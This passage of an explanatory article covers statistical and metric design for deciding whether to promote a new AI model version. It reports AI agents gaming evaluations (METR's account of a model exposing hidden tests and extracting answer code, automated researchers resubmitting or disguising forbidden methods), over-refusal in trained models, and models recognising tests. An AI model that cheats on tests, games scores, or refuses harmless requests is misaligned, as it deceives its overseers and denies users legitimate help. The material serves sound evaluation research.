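- Standard error: SE = √[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n] = √[(0.13 − 0.0009) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0114
- 95% interval: d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 0.8 to 5.2 points

The result changes if the developer treats the scores as two separate samples, with p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.73:

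- Standard error: SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.2100 + 0.1971) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0202
- 95% interval: about −1 to 7 points

The gain is the same, but the interval now includes zero. With separate samples, each version would need about 3,150 cases to match the precision of the paired comparison. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the developer subtracts one result from the other. The covariance of the two results, 0.650 − 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.139, measures this tendency. Subtracting it twice from 0.4071 leaves 0.1291, the figure in the paired formula.

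The same method works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. The developer subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's on each test case, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If 1,000 questions concern only 50 products, a fault with one product can affect 20 questions at once, and the real uncertainty is greater than the formulas give. The developer should then calculate the interval by product.

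Answering each case several times can narrow the interval further. If each version answers every case K times, and the developer averages those results before subtracting, the standard error becomes

SE = √[(D + P/K) / n]

where D is the variance of the difference that comes from the choice of cases and P is the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. More repetitions shrink only P, while more cases shrink both terms.

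Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For a typical pair of models that solve about half of them, the smallest difference that reaches the 95% level is about 11 points with separate samples and one answer per question. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The benefit can be larger for nearly identical versions, as a candidate and its incumbent often are. In one comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, Wang found that prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified was about six times as large as data noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total noise to about a quarter.

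### What the lost cases reveal

The 50 cases that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong are called negative flips. They make up 5% of all cases but 7.1% of the 700 that used to work. Researchers use both denominators, so it's worth checking which one a reported rate uses. Negative flips matter because they often occur where users have learned not to expect faults. A customer who has successfully cancelled orders through the shop's assistant for a year has little reason to check the next cancellation.

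A small net change in accuracy can hide many gains and losses on individual questions. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, compared ways of teaching a model that answers questions about images to decline when no offered answer is correct. One method lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would probably have considered the change harmless.

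Some differences between two versions' answers are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) separated noise from lasting changes by asking each model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two small versions of Meta's open model, comparing single answers flagged 329 questions as changed. For 83 of them, about a quarter, the repeated answers showed no reliable change. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions where the model's success rate had reliably changed. These shares are rough because the paper's figures for this update imply two different totals of reliably changed questions, 426 and 591.

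In the example with 1,000 cases, the developer can judge the 50 losses by comparing two runs of the unchanged incumbent. If those runs differ in 90 cases, with about 45 in each direction, 50 losses are unremarkable. If they differ in only 10, the candidate has probably broken something. The developer can then rerun both versions several times on the lost cases. The incumbent needs fresh runs too, since these cases were selected partly because it got them right the first time.

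Developers would save work if they could predict negative flips from the models' behaviour. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) investigated this using five updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, each update lost between 25% and 29% of the answers that the old version had got right. Even the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, which raised accuracy by 14.2 points, lost 217 of 880 correct answers. The losses on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%. Some of these flips may be noise or lucky guesses by the old version, because each version answered each question only once.

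Sheng and Lu first tried to predict the flips from the new model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, and then checked whether other signals improved the prediction. They scored each predictor by the chance that it rates a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that stayed correct, so guessing scores 0.5. Confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.57 to 0.68 on a harder mathematics test. Signals that compared the old and new models, such as the difference between the probabilities they gave the same answer, often helped with hard mathematics and programming, but no signal worked best everywhere.

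The good results for confidence also depended on knowing that the old answer was right, which a developer usually doesn't know in live use. Without that knowledge, the figure for MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three examples they examined, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The largest gain was about three problems on a 164-problem programming test, and Sheng and Lu had chosen the signals after seeing the results. For now, these signals are better for deciding which cases to inspect first than for replacing a direct comparison.

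Negative flips can also arise when a developer replaces only one component. Irankhah and Arif studied upgrades to the retriever, the component that searches for documents. They replaced BM25, which matches keywords, with each of three neural-network retrievers. They tested the retrievers on three collections of questions and counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the first k results. The table shows the results for BGE, one of the new retrievers, with k = 10.

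| Collection | Questions | BM25 successes | BGE successes | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 1,600 | 2,777 | 1,274 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 6,484 | 7,088 | 747 | 143 |
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 306 | 462 | 184 | 28 |

Irankhah and Arif tested 45 combinations of retriever, collection and k. In every combination, the new retriever found more overall but failed on some searches where the old one had succeeded. When only the top result counted, it lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the old one's successes. The loss rate also depended on the definition of success. HotpotQA questions often require several passages, and when all of them had to appear among the first ten results, the loss rate rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%.

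A broken search doesn't always lead to a worse answer. Irankhah and Arif gave a small language model the old and new passages for the 143 HotpotQA questions whose search BGE had broken. The answer went from right to wrong in 24 cases (17%), compared with 6% of control questions where both searches had worked. In the other 119 cases, the model had already been wrong with the old passages. A stronger model might have answered more of those questions correctly with the old passages, so more of its answers could have become wrong with the new ones.

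Merging the old and new search results prevented many of the losses. On Natural Questions, one merging method cut the number of searches BGE broke from 97 to 23, but the net gain also fell, from 1,177 to 873. On HotpotQA, the same method reduced the losses and increased the net gain. Developers therefore don't always have to choose between keeping old successes and gaining new ones, but they have to count both to find out.

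Reading the lost cases is also useful. The 80 wins in the shop's test may outweigh the 50 losses if the losses have nothing in common. But if 30 of the losses involve customers with two open orders, the developer has found a specific fault to fix and a good candidate for a new guardrail metric.

### Testing parts separately and together

Once a comparison shows a gain or a loss, an ablation, which removes a part of the system, can help find the cause. The developer can also replace the part, as long as everything else stays fixed. Zhang changed only the threshold in a method that estimates whether a question is answerable and declines when the estimate falls below that threshold. With the usual threshold, the system correctly declined 92% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 answers that had been right. With a threshold chosen to limit such losses, it correctly declined 74% and lost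 8. The change in threshold therefore explains why the system kept so many more right answers.

Without an ablation, it can be hard to tell how much each of several changes contributed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts. OpenAI describes both settings as helpful, but the 25-point gain is their combined effect. To separate their contributions, a developer would test four versions of the system, with neither setting, with each setting alone, and with both.

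Testing the same four versions can show when two changes that are harmless separately do harm together. Suppose the shop shortens the assistant's memory, so that it no longer sees the start of a long conversation. This does no harm by itself, because the assistant asks for the order number again. Separately, the shop adds an instruction never to ask customers for the same information twice, which is harmless as long as the assistant can still see the first answer. With both changes, the assistant can no longer see the order number and isn't allowed to ask for it again, so it guesses.

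In numbers, the assistant might cancel the right order 96% of the time with neither change, 96% with each one alone, and 89% with both. The interaction is the part of the combined result that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = both − memory only − instruction only + neither = 89 − 96 − 96 + 96 = −7 points

Testing each change separately could not reveal these 7 points, no matter how many cases the tests used. OpenAI took a similar risk when it combined several changes in the GPT‑4o update. Estimating an interaction precisely takes more data than estimating a single effect, because the estimate combines the noise of four measurements instead of two.

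Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten changes can form 1,024 versions. A developer can instead test the full bundle against the current version, then test the bundle with each change removed in turn, which takes 12 versions in all. This shows what each change contributes when the others are present, but it can miss changes that duplicate each other. If two lines in a prompt forbid the same thing, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would. When two changes seem to do the same job, it makes sense to test removing them together as well.

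### Drift across releases and absolute floors

Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor can let quality decline gradually. Suppose the shop accepts a loss of up to 1 percentage point in correct cancellations per release, and each of ten releases in a row loses half a point. Every release passes without anyone making an exception or misreading a result, but the share of correct cancellations falls from 96% to 91% because the baseline drops with each release.

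More data for each comparison would not solve this problem, since a half-point loss is within the limit even if the developer measures it perfectly. The developer can solve it by keeping an older version as a fixed reference and comparing each candidate with both that version and the current one. If the shop also limits the total loss since the reference to 2 points, the fifth release fails, because the loss has reached 2.5 points. The accumulated loss is also easier to detect. With a standard error of 1.1 points, as in the paired example, a half-point loss is too small to distinguish from noise, while a 5-point loss is more than four standard errors.

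The developer has to keep the reference version able to run, because its old score goes out of date for the same reasons as a published one. The reference itself may eventually stop being useful, for instance when the shop sells products that the old version knows nothing about. Before retiring it, the developer can run the old and new references on the same cases so the record of accumulated losses doesn't restart at zero.

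Even a fixed reference may not be good enough, so the developer also needs a minimum result that doesn't depend on any earlier version. Suppose customers ask how to fix a tall wardrobe to the wall so that it can't fall on a child. The incumbent gives correct instructions 70% of the time and the candidate 80%. The candidate is better, but it still answers wrongly one time in five, and a mistake here could injure someone.

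A weak current version also makes the comparison less informative. In the experiments by Sheng and Lu, the old models answered only 28% to 33% of questions correctly on GPQA, a difficult science test on which guessing gives 25%. The new versions got 29% to 47% of those correctly answered questions wrong, but many of the old models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the losses are weak evidence that the update damaged any real ability.

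Failing to meet the floor should not automatically rule out a candidate, because the current version may be even worse. Rejecting the better wardrobe assistant would leave customers with the version that is wrong 30% of the time. The shop would do better to have its staff answer these questions until a version meets the floor, and to use the candidate for everything else if it meets the other requirements.

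## Choosing several metrics that can fail separately

A floor or a margin protects only the qualities that someone measures. A developer can choose what to measure in three steps:

1. List the qualities that the change could affect, including those it is not meant to improve.
2. For each metric, ask how the candidate could score better without being better.
3. Add a metric that would reveal this, then ask the same question about the new metric.

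For the furniture shop's assistant, the result might look like this:

| Quality | First metric | How a worse version could win | Metric that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Rating after the conversation | It promises refunds the shop doesn't owe | Share of promised refunds that are valid |
| Saves the customer time | Messages per conversation | Customers give up | Share who contact the shop again within a week |
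| Cancels what the customer wants | Cancellations completed | It picks an order without asking | Share applied to the right order |
| Stops fraud | Share of false refund claims it declines | It declines most claims | Share of valid claims it declines |

The last row concerns over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. An assistant could stop all fraud by declining every claim, or avoid turning away honest customers by approving every claim. To do well on both metrics, it must distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones, which makes it much harder to do well on both by accident than on either alone.

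The third step could go on forever, but it is reasonable to stop once every remaining way to inflate one metric would lower another. Each extra metric also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the decision rule has to account for how many there are.

### Guardrails in web experiments

Web companies learned to ask these questions from their own A/B tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leadership judged the search engine's progress by query share and revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those two measures.

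This happens because people who don't find what they want search again, and the ads look more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until the customers leave.

They then split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose 100 users have 5 sessions each and make 2 queries per session, for 1,000 queries in total. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.4 while sessions per user fall to 4.8, total queries rise 15% to 1,152, even though people are coming back less often.

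The experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that factor does not measure quality. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people return. Queries per session should usually fall, but a fall is good only if people complete their task, since it can also mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's evaluation, and wanted revenue to rise only where it did not reduce such measures of engagement, which is also the reasoning behind guardrail metrics.

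The bug accidentally tested Bing's metrics, and a developer can run the same kind of test on purpose. The shop could build a version of its assistant that cancels a random order whenever a customer has more than one. If none of the shop's metrics gets worse, it needs another metric before it evaluates any real candidate.

A metric can also improve because the change affects how it is measured. In another Bing experiment, extra code ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. It slowed the site slightly, but the number of recorded clicks went up. The delay probably gave the tracking more time to record clicks that are lost when the next page loads too soon. An AI candidate could gain in a similar way if it formats its answers so that the scoring script can read more of them. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe twelve common ways to misread metrics in such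 experiments and warn that good metrics are not enough.

A suspiciously large gain can still be real. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new title layout at Bing that set off a "revenue too high" alert within hours. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as counting the same revenue twice, but this 12% gain was real. It was worth over $100 million a year in the United States and held up when Bing repeated the experiment several times. The opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, adds that user-experience metrics such as sessions per user did not significantly worsen. A double-counting bug would also have raised measured revenue, so Bing could not have judged the layout by revenue alone.

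Harmful side effects seem to be common. According to Spotify's page *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a regression. The page promotes Spotify's testing software, and some of the regressions may have been false alarms.

### Measuring cheating as a separate result

AI agents can raise a score by breaking the rules of the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that cheating had made one of its main measurements, the time horizon, unusable for GPT‑5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT‑5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden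 code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

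Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. The highest is about 24 times as long. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

Each method has its own flaw. Counting cheating as success rewards it, while counting it as failure hides whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The choice can even decide which of two versions looks better, as in this invented example with 100 tasks:

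| Result | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 60 | 58 |
| Cheated | 5 | 20 |
| Failed | 35 | 22 |

The candidate's success rate rises by 13 points if cheating counts as success, falls by 2 points if it counts as failure, and rises from 63% to 73% if the developer leaves out tasks where the model cheated. The three original rows are more useful than any of these summaries because they show that the candidate cheats four times as often and is no better at completing tasks honestly.

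A cheating rate therefore belongs among the guardrails, although a candidate can beat the current version on this metric too without being better. The rate counts only detected cheating, so a model that hides its cheating better gets a lower rate. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they may have learned to evade detection. The wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to test both versions in the same harness.

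### How much ten metrics are worth

Ten metrics are worth much less than ten independent pieces of evidence if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose each of *n* metrics has an error with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent metrics has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent metrics the *n* correlated ones are worth:

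m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 metrics | Worth of 100 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of metrics is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent ones, so adding one metric that errs for different reasons helps more than adding ninety of the same kind.

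Metrics that fail independently are also less likely to all miss the same harm. Suppose each of five metrics has a 30% chance of missing it. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a shared judge model that can't recognise it, the chance stays at 30%.

The correlation between errors is hard to measure because nobody knows the true quality exactly. Researchers instead measure how closely benchmark scores agree across models. They often use factor analysis, a method from psychology, treating benchmarks as exam questions and models as test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each.

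Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. A single combined score accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. If errors were as closely correlated as the scores, the twelve benchmarks would be worth 1.24 independent ones under the formula.

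Other studies have found a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores, like Zhu's, came from Artificial Analysis, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

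These results don't justify dropping eleven of the twelve tests. Correlated scores can reflect shared quality as well as shared error. Scores also agree partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, and removing its influence lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. According to Zhu, an earlier study by Kearns found that correcting for model size reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. The current version and its proposed replacement are often almost the same age and size, so a developer can't rely on those factors to move their scores together.

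Researchers also disagree about the number of separate abilities. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors, and Maimon and colleagues, who found eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the counting rule. In Zhu's own data, four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work did not form a separate factor. Still, with linear prediction methods, several factors predicted a model's missing benchmark scores better than one factor did. The improvement was small, at about 4% of the variance of a typical benchmark, and one factor predicted better when the methods were based on decision trees.

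When deciding whether to promote a new version, the most relevant correlation is between changes in the metrics from one version to the next. The shop can't use ratings as a substitute for correct cancellations, because the new line in the prompt improved one and damaged the other. This would be true even if the shop compared twenty assistants and found that those with good ratings nearly always cancelled the right orders too. If the shop has kept results from past releases, it can check how often the two metrics changed in the same direction.

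### Safety scores that follow capability

A more capable model can get a better safety score without behaving more safely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and judges whether the actions are safe. The paper scored the same judgements in several ways and compared the scores with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 20 models.

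Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16. A developer who promoted a candidate for its higher balanced accuracy might therefore be rewarding general knowledge.

A model that calls every record safe gets a perfect specificity score, so being less closely tied to knowledge doesn't by itself make specificity a better safety metric. The developer also needs to measure the share of unsafe records that the model catches, for the same reason that the shop needs both of its fraud metrics.

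The paper also shows that such correlations can be unreliable when they come from only a few models. Among seven models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The approximate 95% interval for seven models runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so even those data were consistent with no correlation. The interval for 18 models is still wide, at roughly −0.45 to +0.48, so the two scores may be related.

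*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict. A developer can look for safety gains that capability doesn't explain by reporting capability next to every safety score. A rise in safety without a rise in capability is better evidence of safer behaviour than a rise in both.

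### An automated search with several metrics

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, put a set of metrics under heavy optimisation pressure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could see how earlier methods had scored. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

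The agents optimised for three to five benchmarks per behaviour. Each had to differ from the others in subject, data source, scoring method or form of interaction. The researchers also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9. A higher score would leave little room for improvement, while a lower one might mean the model lacked an ability the test requires. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 answers from each benchmark to check that it measured the behaviour.

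The result on each benchmark was the share of headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 and the trained one 0.80, the method has closed 50% of the headroom. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of 42%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero.

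In one run on sycophancy, the agents could use only simple training on public data. Their best method closed 41.0% of the headroom on one benchmark but 1.5% on another, and its overall score under this rule was just 6.0%. The rule is harsh, since a tiny loss that may be due to noise erases every other gain.

The researchers hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents to test whether the improvements would carry over to new tests. The table shows the best overall score in each main run and how the held-out test differed.

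| Behaviour | Headroom closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of attacks |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
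| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pressure over several turns |

The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten behaviours, but some of these tests were more demanding than others. The held-out games for power seeking came from the same collection as two of the optimised benchmarks, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on prompt injection, where the held-out test also used a different format.

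The researchers then used the held-out results to choose one method per behaviour for two further checks. In the first, they ran Petri, a tool that uses one model to probe another in simulated conversations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length. In the second, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out tests persisted.

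A higher overall score did not always mean safer behaviour in the audits. For deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The comparison covers only four methods for each of two behaviours, but it suggests that the benchmarks were more useful for identifying poor methods than for choosing among good ones.

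Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

A monitoring system and a further review found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none won.

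### Optimising one benchmark instead of several

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by having a team of agents optimise only one. The team worked on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model processes, using the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others that the agents had not optimised. The negative figure means that the model became worse on one of them.

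The arithmetic mean of these three results is 20.3%, which looks like a modest success. The geometric-mean rule gives zero.

The same method closed 69.4% on a third unseen benchmark, InjecAgent, which was the held-out test for prompt injection in the main experiment. A developer who optimised one benchmark and checked the result only on InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked in general. A single held-out test can miss the same faults as the metric it is meant to check.

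A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to help with something harmful, gave similar results. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The table shows how much of the headroom the median agent's best method closed on the benchmark its team optimised.

| Optimised benchmark | Headroom closed |
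|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that it had not seen. Each winner improved on one benchmark and got worse on two, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

These runs also had an over-refusal gate, which rejected methods that made the model decline too many harmless requests. The rejected methods scored far higher on the benchmark being optimised. They closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required at least 58%. Without the gate, the search would have favoured models that refused almost everything.

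### When the highest score loses

The over-refusal gate also decided the outcome of a larger run. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The researchers scored each behaviour with Petri audits, then multiplied the geometric mean of the improvements by the share of behaviours that improved. A method that closes 40% of the headroom on five of the ten behaviours therefore scores 20, the same as one that closes 20% on all ten.

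That equality illustrates a warning in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, that a single safety score hides the reason a system received it. The researchers kept the ten separate results and added four gates, each aimed at a way to score well without being safer:

- A model that writes nonsense is harmless, so they checked that its answers were coherent.
- A model might behave well because it recognises the test, so they checked for signs of this.
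- A large gain on one behaviour could hide a loss on another, so they rejected any significant loss.
- A model can avoid harm by refusing more, so they rated over-refusal from 1 to 10.

Of the 340 scored submissions, 73 failed at least one gate, and 69 of those failed on over-refusal. The submission with the highest score, 48.02, was rejected, and the winner scored 21.61. The rejected submission beat the winner on nine of the ten behaviours. For example, it closed 57.8% of the headroom on self-harm, compared with 13.3% for the winner.

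The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from another developer. Its four highest-scoring submissions failed both a mathematics test and the over-refusal gate. The table compares both winners with the best submissions that failed only the over-refusal gate.

| Model | Score | Over-refusal (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 48.02 | 1.871 (1.719 to 2.028) | 1.024 | Rejected |
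| GLM-4-32B | 21.61 | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.024 | Won |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.81 | 1.034 (1.011 to 1.061) | 1.005 | Rejected |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.66 | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) | 1.005 | Won |

A submission failed only if its whole interval lay above the limit, which was the upper end of the untrained model's interval. The rejection of the 48.02 submission is convincing because its over-refusal was far above the limit. The decision between the two Qwen submissions is much less certain because their intervals largely overlap. The GLM winner also probably refuses slightly more than the untrained model, which had a rating of 1.011. When two 95% intervals barely touch, an ordinary test would usually find the difference significant.

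The trade-off was mainly between safety and helpfulness. Many submissions improved all ten safety behaviours together, and the gate against significant losses rejected only two GLM submissions and no Qwen ones. A developer who checked only whether one kind of harm had replaced another would have missed this trade-off. However, the over-refusal ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, so they may miss refusals that occur in ordinary use.

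Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, closed 65% of the headroom on the ten behaviours from the main experiment. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This shows that the method can work on a much larger model, but the comparison covers only those ten behaviours, so it doesn't show that the two versions are almost equally safe overall.

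### What the capability gate missed

The main experiment's capability gate used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The gate rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues report that the gate could miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

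This weakness comes partly from the small tests and partly from the rule itself. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of one score is 3.2 points. Two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 2 × 1.96 × 3.2, or about 13 points. Testing the difference directly would detect a drop of 1.96 × √2 × 3.2, or about 9 points. A paired comparison could detect a smaller drop.

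The missed drops were probably real, at least in part. IFEval scores fell in all ten main runs, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. If training had no effect on this ability and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The runs weren't fully independent, because they used the same questions and some used the same model, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Anthropic nevertheless claims in its summary of the study that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The blog version of the paper more cautiously describes capability as "largely" preserved.

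A non-inferiority margin would have required evidence that the loss was small. If the developer accepts a loss of up to 5 points but tests on 200 questions with separate samples, the interval extends about 9 points either side of the observed difference, so even a candidate with the same score as the incumbent would not pass. Around 650 questions would reduce the 9 points to 5, but an equally good candidate would still pass only about half the time. To approve good candidates reliably, the developer needs even more questions or a paired comparison.

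The gate also covered only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Claude models served as the researchers, the monitors and the judge in the Petri audits, so a blind spot they share could have affected several checks at once. The study didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

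Some failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, which left the automated researchers with no score to improve. Someone has to look for such failures before a developer can choose a metric for them.

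## Searching for failures on purpose

A benchmark estimates how often a system fails on a given set of cases, while an adversarial evaluation estimates how badly someone can make it fail with a stated amount of effort. The effort is part of the result, because finding no failures in a month of searching is stronger evidence than finding none in an afternoon, and a long enough search will find some fault in almost any system.

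Suppose 0.4% of the furniture shop's customers ask to cancel an order when they have two open, and with the new prompt the assistant cancels the wrong one half the time. A random sample of 500 conversations contains, on average, two such customers and one wrong cancellation, a failure rate of 0.2%. A tester who suspects the problem writes 20 conversations of this kind and sees about ten failures, a rate of 50%. Both rates are correct. The tester's conversations make the fault easier to find, but the shop still needs the 0.2% rate to estimate how many customers will have the wrong order cancelled.

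### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a version fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a version that fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n at the 95% level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and in a service with a million conversations a day, a 0.1% failure rate still means 1,000 failures a day.

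Comparing two versions takes more data than checking one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the 95% level, the number of trials per version is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

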